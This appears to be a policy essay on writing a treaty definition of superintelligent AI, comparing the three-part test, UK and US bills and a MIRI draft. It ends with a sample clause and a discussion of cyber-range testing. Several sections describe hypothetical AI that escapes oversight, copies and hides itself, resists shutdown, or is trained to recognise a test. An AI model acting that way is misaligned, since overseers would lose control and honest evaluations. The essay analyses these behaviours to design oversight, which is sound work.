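# Defining superintelligent AI in a treaty: capability tests and the expert panel that would apply them

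## What a treaty definition of superintelligent AI has to do

A superintelligence would be an intellect far beyond that of humans in nearly every field. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design better machines than people can, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the current term with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. For decades, mostly philosophers and computer scientists discussed the idea. Now campaigners, some legislators and a number of AI scientists want states to ban building such systems by treaty, much as many states have renounced nuclear and biological weapons.

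A treaty on superintelligent AI has to state which systems it covers, and someone has to decide whether a given system is one of them. Under one proposal, a system would count as superintelligent if it can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability (the three-part test). A panel of experts from the parties (the states that have joined the treaty) would judge whether a system meets this test, and the panel's formal finding would be called a determination.

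### A philosopher's idea and a legal category

Good and Bostrom were asking what would follow if such an intellect existed. A loose description is enough for that question, because it does not depend on exactly where ordinary AI stops. A ban, however, has to specify that boundary. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review that collects 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI, sorts definitions by whether they are meant for building AI, studying its effects on society, or regulating it. A definition that suits one purpose may work badly for another.

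A treaty that defined superintelligent AI as "far beyond humans in nearly every field" would leave open how many fields count as nearly all, and whether the comparison is with the average person or the best. Researchers usually test such things with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, but the review reports doubts about whether a machine's result on an exam written for people, such as the bar exam, means much. People also tend to think of "real" machine intelligence as about to arrive and seldom as a system already in use, so a state with a system to protect could always reply that the threshold is a little higher. This is a bigger problem between states than within one, because states usually have to agree on the facts before a ban can have any effect.

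Bloomington, Indiana, has already run into this problem. Its council voted 7–0 to ban "artificial superintelligence", and on 19 November 2026 Mayor Kerry Thomson announced that she would veto the ordinance. According to Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026), she accepted that AI carries risks but objected that the text left open how the city would identify violations, what authority it had over them and what enforcement would require. She was also troubled by the prospect of monitoring private digital activity. The broadcaster explains the term as technology capable of "vastly outperforming any human" on measures of intelligence and of improving itself, which is close to the philosopher's definition. Dave Rollo, who wrote the ordinance, conceded that the city cannot enforce it at present. A treaty with the same wording would leave its parties with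 the same questions the mayor raised.

### The jobs of the definition

Most obviously, the definition has to establish what the treaty bans, which also determines how far the panel's authority extends. Drafters often cannot describe the danger itself in terms that an inspector can check, so they use a proxy, which may fail to cover what they meant to ban or become outdated. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 was meant to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, but its text banned only placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send a nuclear warhead through space and bring it down before it completed a circuit of the Earth, so the warhead was not, strictly, in orbit. In the 1990s, US export controls restricted "high-performance computers" above 195 million theoretical operations per second, and as hardware improved, officials had to update the figure six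 times within a decade. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* treats both cases as "governance misspecification", where the term in the law does not match the law's purpose.

The three-part test names the feared abilities directly, with hardly any use of proxies, so a developer has less room to comply with the wording while defeating its purpose. However, nobody can see these abilities from outside. An inspector can track an orbit or add up a computer's operations, but has no instrument that detects an ability to upend international stability.

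Developers also have to be able to tell from the definition, in advance, whether the treaty would ban a system they plan to build. The review records a suggestion that it should be possible to apply a regulatory definition to a model before deployment, and ideally before development. For a ban on development, being able to apply the definition before development matters most. If a panel can test only finished systems, a banned system will already exist when the panel identifies it, and its developer will have broken the treaty either unknowingly or by taking a known risk.

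Criminal penalties make a clear definition more important, because it is unfair to jail people for crossing a line that nobody could have identified beforehand. The ban that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in the US Congress in September 2026 would allow up to 20 years in prison for reckless breaches of certain provisions, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

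Once the panel determines that a system meets the definition, the treaty would have to impose duties, such as halting a training run, securing the model or admitting inspectors, and then sanctions if a party refuses. The panel must therefore give a yes-or-no answer about a specific system on a specific date, though scientists facing the same evidence would often rather give a probability.

These demands conflict, so it is hard to meet them all. The legal scholar Jonas Schuett, whose criteria the review adopts as a starting point, wants a definition that is neither too broad nor too narrow and is also precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. But a precise threshold becomes outdated, as the export controls did, and a flexible one leaves developers unsure what it covers. Giving the judgment to a panel makes the definition more flexible but less certain, because the text can stay short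 and general while experts apply it case by case. How worthwhile that trade-off is depends on how well a developer can predict the experts' decisions.

### Where the three-part test comes from

ControlAI is a non-profit group that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence because it regards the technology as a human extinction threat. Its *Campaign Statement* opens with a definition of superintelligent AI, which covers any system able to "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The statement then calls for an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit the development of such systems.

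ControlAI wrote this definition for lawmakers. Andrea Miotti (2026) of ControlAI reported in March that the group, with a team of fewer than 15 people, had briefed 279 lawmakers, and that more than 110 in Britain had joined a coalition recognising superintelligence as a national security threat. In the longer term, the group wants a coalition of states to prevent superintelligence with the tools of nuclear non-proliferation, including inspections and sanctions. The phrasing suits lawmakers because it avoids any comparison with human intellect and names things that defence and foreign ministers are already responsible for. It is shrewd as persuasion, but its one use in law so far has been early and modest.

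That was the "kill switch" amendment. By March 2026 a member of the coalition, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, had submitted a new clause to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the country's rules on protecting networks and essential services. Eleven other MPs sponsored it: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and an independent. Under the text in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), regulations could give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems that it runs, in an emergency. To act, the minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that

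- there was a security or operational compromise of a relevant network or information system,
- the use of an AI system at a data centre had caused it or contributed to it, and
- it posed a catastrophic risk, for example of large-scale disruption to essential services or large-scale harm to human life.

The clause defines "data centre", "AI system" and "catastrophic risk", among other terms, but not superintelligence, although ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* claims that it does and that its passage could be the first time any law has done so. The three-part wording appears only at the very end, in subsection (12)(c), in a list of topics that a minister's six-monthly report to Parliament would have to consider. That item covers systems with the three abilities "including systems described as 'superintelligent AI'", which makes superintelligent AI one part of a larger class and does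 not specify who does the describing. The shutdown power applies when a minister believes a compromise is under way, whatever the AI can do, so it does not depend on the phrase. The test has therefore appeared in a parliamentary paper, but it served none of the functions there that a treaty would require of it.

Sobel's amendment probably fell, since backbench clauses seldom pass without government support. On 3 June 2026 UK Parliament listed it with "no decision". Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records it in the group of amendments before the Commons on 16 June. Valerie Vaz MP (2026), in her note on the bill's remaining stages, counts three votes that day. One was on new clause 13, a digital sovereignty strategy, which lost by 77 to 255, and another was on new clause 14, a register of hostile foreign powers. It is unconfirmed whether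 the third was on Sobel's clause. The bill went on to the House of Lords. In September Sobel returned with a separate bill to ban superintelligence, which ControlAI had drawn up, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

### Who wants a ban and who does not

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. A year later the campaign had intensified. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot". When world leaders at the UN called for pacing and coordination, Aguirre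 (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said the urgency required practical solutions. Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, reported that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, had asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back Sobel's bill and to use the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue a treaty.

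*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the British government declined to back a ban but did not rule out narrower measures against national security risks. On 30 November, Burnham presented his own programme to a committee of MPs. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four safeguards: human control of AI systems, openness by developers about risks and incidents, independent assessment, and benefit to the public. He wants G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November 2027. The four safeguards do not include a ban, and states could adopt all of them without defining superintelligence.

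Other official initiatives that autumn took a similar approach. At a summit in Barbados in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* adds that he wants the framework in place by 2027, with independent oversight. President Emmanuel Macron told the same summit that 18 heads of state and government had signed a "Paris Call for AI Security". Press accounts of these proposals mention neither a ban on superintelligence nor a definition of it.

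The Sanders–Casar bill was still in committee in the US Congress in November. Democrats won both houses that month, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, find it unclear what the party will do about AI. Treaties are also negotiated by the president, and President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September, "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams, a progressive US news site. A ban without the United States would not cover many of the companies most likely to build superintelligent AI.

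A reply to Miotti in the online magazine Persuasion, by a writer with a long career in computing, argues that the campaigners misdescribe the danger. The writer considers intelligence a subjective judgment, more like beauty or virtue than a quantity, so it makes little sense to speak of machines exceeding ours. The writer also argues that self-improvement cannot continue indefinitely, because virtually every real process reaches a point where it improves no further, and that machines will not develop goals of their own. The writer supports government standards and wants independent experts to test and approve the more powerful systems, but fears that a ban would also block vaccines and other tools that people may need to survive.

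The objection about intelligence is a good one against the philosopher's definition, but it largely doesn't apply to the three-part test, which a system could meet without anyone comparing its intellect with a person's. The levelling-off argument is weaker than it looks because, even if every process reaches a plateau, the argument gives no reason to think AI will reach its plateau before a system could defeat a state's defences. The worry about lost benefits is harder to answer, and it grows with each harmless system that a careless definition covers.

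Trump's speech also complicated the drafting. He announced that he had directed his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, because "artificial" makes it sound fake, and said he hoped the rest of the world would follow. Common Dreams concluded from his remarks that he did not know the term already had a specific meaning. The change in usage matters because courts in many countries give legal terms their ordinary meaning, and treaty interpretation under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also starts there. If American officials now use "super intelligence" for the chatbot on a tax office's website, a treaty that bans superintelligence without defining it could cover the chatbot, or give a party an excuse to argue that the ban covers nothing in particular. The parties can agree on a special meaning, but they will have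 to spell it out in the text.

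## Writing the definition: the wordings on offer and what each catches

Drafters who want to give "superintelligent AI" a special meaning can borrow from four texts: the three-part test, a bill in the British Parliament, a bill in the US Congress and a model agreement from a research institute. The texts differ a good deal in what they would ban.

Alex Sobel presented the British bill in September 2026. ControlAI drafted it with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg as a first step toward an international agreement, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The published draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines an AI system as superintelligent if it can seriously harm British security through its power to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities, namely the armed forces, the government,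 the intelligence services and the police. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the introduced bill with "capability" where the draft has "capabilities", so the version before Parliament may differ from the draft in other small ways.

ControlAI did not use its own three-part wording in this definition, which mentions neither autonomy nor international stability. This is probably because the bill creates offences punishable by up to life imprisonment, and a court can more easily decide whether a system could defeat the police than whether it could upend international stability.

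The scope of the American text, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is harder to establish because its sponsors changed their description of the bill within three weeks. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office on 3 September, announced it as forthcoming. Sanders and Casar's summary from before the bill's introduction, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" capabilities that match or exceed those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks. It also included systems able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, for example by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

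The definition in the 23 September press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, is narrower. The system must exceed human performance "across most domains" or be capable enough "to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government". A system that merely equals competent people at a wide range of office work would meet the earlier definition but not this one. The release also omits the phrase about easy modification.

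Press accounts add further versions. The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" without mentioning domains, which, read literally, could include a chess program. The same report uses the phrase "plan and execute", and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* uses similar wording, while The Standard refers to AI that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. A system that can only carry out somebody else's plan might satisfy The Standard's version but not the other two. A treaty drafter should copy from the text in Congress rather than from a summary, because only that text could bind anyone.

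The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about uncontrollable AI, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI whose cognitive performance is so far above the human level that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This threshold is so high that an AI that could overthrow every government but not destroy humanity would fall below it. MIRI can set it this high because the draft relies mainly on limits on the computing power used to train AI.

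| Text | What the system must be able to do | Whom it threatens | Comparison with people? | Must it act by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-part test | "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability" | An unspecified nation, and international stability | No | Yes |
| UK bill (published draft) | Seriously damage UK security by defeating or evading the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police | The United Kingdom | No | Not stated |
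| US bill (release of 23 September) | Exceed humans across most domains, or destroy or disempower humanity | Humanity, or nobody in particular if it exceeds humans | Yes, as one of two alternatives | Not stated |
| MIRI draft agreement | Plan and carry out the destruction of humanity through superhuman cognition | Humanity | Yes, as the source of the danger | Implied by "plan" |

### Where the texts stand

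None of the four is law. The Senate version of the US bill (S. 5493) went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version (H.R. 10538) to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, according to The Standard. Both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

A new attempt would have better odds, but still poor ones. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, and the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" against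 recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. A bill that narrow might not need to define superintelligence.

In Britain, the House of Commons listed the second reading of Sobel's bill, its first debate on principle, for Friday 13 November 2026. Backbench bills share only a few hours on such Fridays, so MPs never reach most of them, and it is unconfirmed whether they reached this one. The government had already declined to support it, and Pinsent Masons notes that such bills very rarely become law. If it passed, ControlAI's draft would oblige the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide prohibition, and British negotiators would presumably bring the statute's definition to the talks. They would have to rewrite it, since other states will not sign a treaty that protects only the United Kingdom's security.

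### Comparing AI with people, or asking what it could bring about

The US bill's wording, "exceeds human cognitive performance", compares a system with people. The UK bill and the three-part test instead describe a result the system could cause. MIRI's draft combines the two by requiring superhuman performance great enough to make the destruction possible.

A definition that compares a system with people is easier to test than one based on the harm it could do. Testers can give the system the same tasks as human professionals, without attacking a government or simulating an attack on one. Drafters also don't have to foresee how the system might do harm, which matters because a system that outperforms people at nearly everything may well find methods the drafters never thought of.

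The first problem with counting domains is that it ignores which ones are dangerous. Suppose the parties list 100 fields of human work. A system that beats people in 51 harmless fields would exceed them across most domains, while one that beats them in only ten would not, even if the ten include hacking, virology and persuasion. Drafters could give the dangerous fields more weight, but they would then be deciding which results they fear, and they could name those results directly instead. The comparison also covers systems that people would want to keep, such as a research system that outperforms scientists in most fields but cannot act outside its laboratory.

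A result-based definition doesn't cover that system, and it doesn't become outdated when engineers find a new way to build AI. Its main weakness is that a system's ability to compromise a state's security depends on the state as well as the system. An AI that could shut down a small country's only electricity company might cause only minor disruption in a large country with hundreds of them. If "national security" means the security of any party, the least-defended party sets the threshold for everyone, and a lawful system could become unlawful when a new state joins. If it means the security of the major powers, small states would get much less from the treaty and have less reason to join.

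Whether a system is above the threshold can also change over time. A banned system may fall back below it after a state repairs its networks, and a lawful system may rise above it after a state connects its power stations to the internet. If the panel never revisited its determinations, they would gradually become wrong even if no AI system had changed. An early sign would be two determinations, a few years apart, that treated similar systems differently and gave no reason.

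A treaty with an expert panel would do better to define superintelligence by result and use comparison with people as evidence. Strong performance across many fields gives the panel grounds to examine a system more closely, but it shouldn't be enough to classify the system as superintelligent. Critics also object that result-based definitions take effect too late, so both bills add rules on precursors, meaning systems, abilities or resources that could help someone build superintelligence.

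### "Can"

Capability is what a system can do when competently set up and prompted, while propensity is what it tends to do without being asked. A developer therefore can't show that a model is unable to attack a network by showing that it refuses every request to do so. Safeguards such as refusal training, filters and limits on access affect how people can use a system, but they usually leave the underlying capability in place. The developer, a government that takes over the developer, or someone who steals the model can remove many of them. A treaty that tested systems with their safeguards on would let a party keep a superintelligence as long as it refused dangerous requests during inspections.

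Testing with safeguards off gives developers no credit for good safeguards. This makes sense for a ban on systems that the parties consider too dangerous to exist, though it would be a poor rule for licensing ordinary AI products, where regulators want to reward careful companies.

Modification is harder to deal with. The phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit", from Sanders and Casar's early summary, would cover a model that lacks a dangerous ability only because its developer has not yet added a tool or a little further training. But in that summary the phrase applies only to the comparison with humans, not to the ability to disempower humanity, where it would matter more. "Easily" also needs a limit. With enough money and time, engineers could turn almost any model into almost any other, so a rule without a limit would ban almost every model. The treaty could specify the size of the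 team, the time it has and the computation it may use, with computation measured as a share of the amount used to train the original model. Since techniques improve, developers will be able to do more with a given share each year, and the panel would have to lower the share from time to time.

The word "can" also leaves open how often the system has to succeed. Suppose an AI breaks into a protected network in one attempt out of 100. If it can make 300 independent attempts, it has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If defenders notice the first failure and shut it out, the chance stays near 1%. A laboratory success rate is therefore not enough to establish whether the system "can" break in. The definition should refer to a realistic prospect of success, taking into account how many attempts a system could make before someone stopped it.

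Reason magazine objects that the US bill appears to ban systems for what they could do, not for harm they have done. This isn't a strong objection to a treaty, since the Biological Weapons Convention already bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons, whether or not they have harmed anyone. The magazine's objection to vagueness is stronger. It mainly criticizes a list of traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, and people who face prison under the bill need a clearer standard than that.

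### "Autonomously"

The word "autonomously" excludes tools that depend on human skill. If a program finds software weaknesses but an intelligence officer chooses the target, plans the break-in and carries it out, the program has not autonomously compromised anything. This limit is justified because without it, a ban on superintelligence would also ban cyberweapons, which many states own and few would give up.

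Many cases fall between that officer and an AI that nobody directs. An official might order an AI to disable a rival's electricity grid and then leave the building. An employee might click "approve" every few minutes without reading the screen. A system might hire people online to enter a building on its behalf.

ControlAI's draft bill has a good answer in its provisions on precursor skills, which define "independently". Its definition of superintelligence has no autonomy requirement. A system has an ability independently if human involvement is "nominal or perfunctory", if it is "limited to providing resources, access, or execution at the direction of the system", or if people otherwise lack meaningful direction or control over the material steps toward the outcome. Involving the clicking employee or the people hired online therefore does not stop a system from qualifying. Involving the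 official who gives one order and leaves probably doesn't either, because the official chooses the goal but does not control the steps.

Elsewhere the draft has a weaker test, for AI that carries out AI research with "material autonomy". Under that test, work doesn't count as autonomous if a person approves each material stage beforehand, even if the person doesn't understand what they are approving. A treaty should avoid this version because a company could comply by hiring someone to approve every stage without checking the work.

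According to LegisLetter's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, an earlier US Senate proposal describes artificial superintelligence partly as AI that can operate autonomously for long periods. Testers can measure how long a system works alone, but a system does not need to do so for months to be dangerous, because an attack on a bank or a power station may take an hour.

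The three-part test is also ambiguous, because "autonomously" comes before "compromise" and may or may not apply to "escape" and "upend". If an engineer smuggles a model out of a data centre, for example, the model has left its developer's oversight but not autonomously, and the wording leaves unclear whether that counts. The text should repeat the requirement for each ability, or state it once at the start so that it clearly applies to all three.

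Autonomy depends largely on how people set a system up. Engineers can run the same model with a human check at every step or with none. The panel should therefore read "autonomously" together with "can" and judge what the system could do if its operators removed the checks. Otherwise, a party could evade the definition by adding an approval step. Inspectors should be suspicious of checks that appear shortly before their visit, and of logs in which a person approved hundreds of steps, each within seconds of the request.

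### "System"

In ordinary usage, "the system" can mean the very large file of numbers that makes up a trained model, the model equipped with tools, or many copies of it working together. The file does nothing until someone runs it on computers. The model can do much more once engineers connect it to a web browser, a memory and software that lets it write and run programs. Its operators can also run a thousand copies and have them divide up a task.

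ControlAI's draft UK bill defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. This is broad enough to include a spam filter, which is harmless because the definition of superintelligence is narrower. However, the bill does not say whether a system's tools or copies count as part of it.

A determination should apply to the model, but the panel should judge the model with the tools and copies that somebody could realistically give it. If the panel judged only the bare file, it would underestimate nearly everything, since a file by itself cannot compromise national security. The owner could evade a determination that covered only one installation by disconnecting the tools, or by building a second installation and calling it a different system.

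The number of copies of a model that can run at once depends on who owns the computers. If one copy needs eight specialised chips, a company with 800 chips can run 100 copies, and a state with 800,000 can run 100,000. The same model might therefore be an ordinary product when the company runs it but a threat to neighbouring countries when the state does. The parties should judge each model by the resources of the best-equipped party, because someone can copy a stolen model in hours, and a finding based on the company's own resources would then be out of date. This standard will bring some models under the definition that their developers could never have used dangerously, and small companies will object that this is unfair, with some justification.

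Groups of different models create a similar gap. Five specialised models that each pass alone might fail together if one plans and the others carry out its instructions. The definition should count such a group as one system, but only if all its models are available to the same operator. Without that limit, the panel would have to examine every possible combination of the world's models.

The definition should also cover models derived from a banned one. Under the draft bill, a British court that convicts someone must order the forfeiture of relevant items, including model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), partially trained models and "any copy, derivative, or backup". A treaty could use similar wording so that a developer could not escape a determination by slightly retraining a banned model and renaming it.

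### "And" or "or"

As written, the three-part test requires all three abilities. The hypothetical systems below show how much this requirement narrows what the test catches. The table assumes that "autonomously" applies to compromising national security but not to upending stability.

| Hypothetical system | Compromises national security? | Escapes oversight? | Upends stability? | With "and" | With "or" |
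|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking agent that can enter a state's defence networks alone, but that its developer can always switch off | Yes | No | No | Allowed | Banned |
| Office assistant that can copy itself to outside computers and hide there | No | Yes | No | Allowed | Banned |
| Tracker on a navy's closed network that locates rivals' nuclear submarines | No | No | Yes | Allowed | Banned |
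| Agent that can shut down one small state's government and resist removal | Yes | Yes | No | Allowed | Banned |
| Agent that can do the same to several nuclear powers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Banned | Banned |
| Research system that outperforms scientists in most fields but cannot act outside its laboratory | No | No | No | Allowed | Allowed |

If "and" joins the definition's conditions, the treaty permits an AI that could bring down a small state's government and that nobody could then remove, so no small state should sign it. If "or" joins them, the treaty bans a mediocre office assistant for being hard to delete, as well as a submarine tracker that is really a problem for nuclear arms control. The research system passes under either wording, though it would fail the US bill's comparison with people.

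The choice between "and" and "or" also affects how often the panel makes mistakes. Suppose the panel detects each ability 80% of the time when a system has it, and that its errors on the three are independent. With "and", it would correctly condemn a system with all three abilities only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.512). Otherwise it would clear a system that meets the definition, which is a false negative. Suppose it also wrongly finds each ability 10% of the time when a system lacks it. With "or", it would condemn about 27% of harmless systems, those with none of the abilities (1 − 0.9³ = 0.271), compared with one in a thousand with "and". These are false positives. In practice, the errors would probably be correlated, since weak testing could hide all three abilities at once, so the difference between the two wordings would be smaller. "And" would still better protect developers from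 false positives, while "or" would better protect potential victims from false negatives.

A combination works better than either. Loss of control distinguishes superintelligence from other dangerous technology, and the campaigners stress it too. ControlAI quotes Sobel, who warned about "superintelligent AI operating beyond human control" when arguing for his earlier amendment. The definition could therefore require the ability to escape oversight together with either of the other two. This would ban the agents that threaten one small state or several nuclear powers and allow the other four systems. It would leave the hacking agent to the law on cyberweapons, provided the developer really can switch it off.

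This also fixes an oddity in the original wording. If a system can compromise the security of a nuclear power and nobody can stop it, international stability is almost certainly lost too. The third part therefore adds very little protection, but because "and" joins the parts, a party can contest a determination on one more point.

The UK bill has a smaller version of the same problem. Its list of authorities ends with "and police forces", so a defendant could argue that a system meets the definition only if it can defeat the army, ministers, intelligence agencies and police together. A court would probably find that one is enough, since the list describes what counts as an authority and in British statutes the plural normally includes the singular. Treaty drafters cannot rely on British rules of interpretation, so they should write "any of the following".

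### How states stalled over autonomous weapons

States have spent years failing to agree on a similar definition, that of lethal autonomous weapons. They began discussing these weapons in Geneva in 2014, under a UN convention that restricts particular conventional weapons, and a formal group of government experts took over in 2017. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a result.

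Governments defined autonomous weapons differently from the start. The United States defined them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which arguably includes some air defences that navies already use. British military doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". No existing system could do that, so Britain could easily promise not to own such weapons. In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised the British definition as out of step with those of other governments. The same year, China proposed defining the weapons by five characteristics, including that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started and that it could learn to exceed human expectations. China supported a ban on using such weapons, but few armies would want a weapon they could not stop, so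 the ban would have restricted China little.

China's list has the same "and" problem in another field. A weapon had to have every characteristic on the list to be banned, so each added characteristic made the ban easier to support and less likely to affect a real weapon. The states endorsed eleven guiding principles in 2019 without a definition, and the chair's draft text did not contain a working description for the group to negotiate over until 2024.

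The definition was not the only obstacle, and perhaps not the main one. Russia and the United States opposed a new binding treaty for reasons that better wording would not have removed, and the argument over words gave reluctant states a respectable way to stall. States that want a ban can agree on a definition quickly. The states that negotiated the 2008 convention on cluster munitions worked outside the UN forum and agreed on a definition that exempts weapons with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if they meet several other conditions, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out of the convention.

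Negotiators could reduce the risk by agreeing on example systems before they agree on wording. Governments that disagree about what "autonomously" means may still agree that a particular hypothetical system should be illegal. An annex of such examples would constrain the panel more than a word like "autonomously" would. It would also expose bad faith early, because negotiators could see whether a government's preferred wording permits every system its own companies are building.

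### A sample clause

The following clause is an illustration and does not come from any bill or treaty. The figures in square brackets are placeholders for negotiation.

> 1. "Superintelligent AI" means an AI system that can, without meaningful human direction:
>    (a) defeat attempts by its operators, and by the authorities of the State where it runs, to monitor, correct or shut it down; and
>    (b) either disable or take control of the government, armed forces or essential services of any Party that maintains the basic defences in Annex A, or destroy the ability of two or more States to deter an attack.
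> 2. A system "can" do something if it would have a realistic prospect of success with its safeguards removed, including after any modification that a skilled team could make within [90 days] using at most [1 per cent] of its training computation.
> 3. An "AI system" means a model together with the tools and number of copies that the best-equipped Party could supply, and any other models available to the same operator that could work with it.
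> 4. Human direction is not "meaningful" if people only choose the goal, approve steps as a formality, supply resources or access, or carry out the system's instructions.
> 5. A determination about a model applies to its copies and to models derived from it until the Panel decides otherwise.
> 6. These meanings apply whatever terms a Party uses in its own laws and documents.
> 7. The Panel shall follow the examples in Annex B of systems that are, and are not, superintelligent AI.

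Paragraph 1(b) replaces "compromise national security" and "upend international stability" with narrower events that experts have a better chance of assessing, though "disable" will still need examples. Paragraph 6 is there because of President Trump's instruction to call all AI "super intelligence".

The reference to basic defences is the part most likely to cause a dispute. It stops the least-defended party from setting the threshold for everyone, but it also permits an AI that could overthrow only a poorly defended government. Poorer states could reasonably demand help with their defences before accepting this wording.

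## Testing whether a system can compromise national security

The phrase "compromise national security" sets no minimum amount of damage. It covers both stealing one defence official's password and switching off a country's air defences. The sample clause narrows the phrase to disabling or taking control of a government, its armed forces or its essential services. The panel would still need to know how long a service must be down before it counts as disabled, and whose services matter.

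### How much damage counts

Drafters could settle the amount of damage with a scale in the annex of examples. The scale below is an illustration.

| Degree | What the state loses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | Control of one system, which its owner can repair | An intruder reads files on one ministry's server |
| Deep access | Secrets, or control of many sensitive systems, while services and forces keep working | An intruder reads most of a defence ministry's secret messages for a year |
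| Disruption | An essential service or part of the armed forces, for days | Bank payments stop nationwide for three days |
| Disablement | The government, armed forces or essential services for weeks, or thousands of lives | The capital has no mains electricity for a month |
| Lasting loss | The ability to defend itself, which it cannot restore without outside help | Air defences and military command fail, and the attacker can disable their replacements |

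The threshold should be disablement. People already cause disruption without AI. In 2021, a criminal gang's ransomware attack led the operator of the largest fuel pipeline in the United States to shut it for several days. If disruption were enough, the treaty would ban AI no more dangerous than that gang, and threats of that size are a matter for the police. Lasting loss is too high a threshold, because few states would join a treaty that protected them only from attacks they could never recover from.

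OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Treaty drafters could reuse the casualty threshold, but the dollar threshold wouldn't work because it exceeds the yearly output of most countries, so an attack could ruin a small state without reaching it. A share of national output would be fairer.

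Deep access is the hardest degree to judge. An intruder who only reads files does no visible damage, but the same access may let the intruder delete the files or send false orders. The panel should therefore consider what the access would have allowed as well as what the intruder did.

### Whose security

In 2022, a criminal gang attacked Costa Rican government institutions, and the finance ministry's tax and customs systems were offline for weeks. The president declared a national emergency. A gang with the same skills would have had far more trouble doing this to the United States or China.

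The sample clause allows for such differences by protecting only parties that maintain a basic standard of defence. But testers can't attack a real party to find out whether a system could disable it, so they need a stand-in.

The stand-in could be an imaginary reference state. Testers would build working networks like those used by a ministry, an electricity company, a bank payment service and a military headquarters, and defend them only to the basic standard. No party would have to reveal its own defences, and a determination wouldn't change whenever a new state joined. The detailed layout would have to stay secret and change from time to time, because a developer who knew the layout could train a model to recognise the test.

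The reference state also needs people and manual backups. When attackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours by operating switches manually. A more automated grid might have stayed down longer, so a state with newer technology is not always safer.

Testers should repeat the attacks against better-defended versions of the same networks. Suppose a system disables the basic version in 60% of attempts, a stronger version in 10%, and the strongest in none. The determination would depend on the 60% result, and the larger parties could use the other results to judge how much protection they have left. Large parties may object that this standard would ban systems that couldn't hurt them. They have a point, but a model that can disable 100 governments is unlikely to leave the rest unaffected. If a cleared system later disabled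 a state that met the basic standard, the parties would know that the reference state had been too easy to defend.

### How a cyber range works

Testers already have a small version of such a stand-in, the cyber range, which is a simulated computer network that people or AI systems can attack without harming anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, has experts build its ranges. AISI describes them as networks of computers, services and weaknesses that form a chain, so an attacker must complete each step to reach the next. The attacker starts with access to the network. Testers count the steps it completes and record whether it reaches the end.

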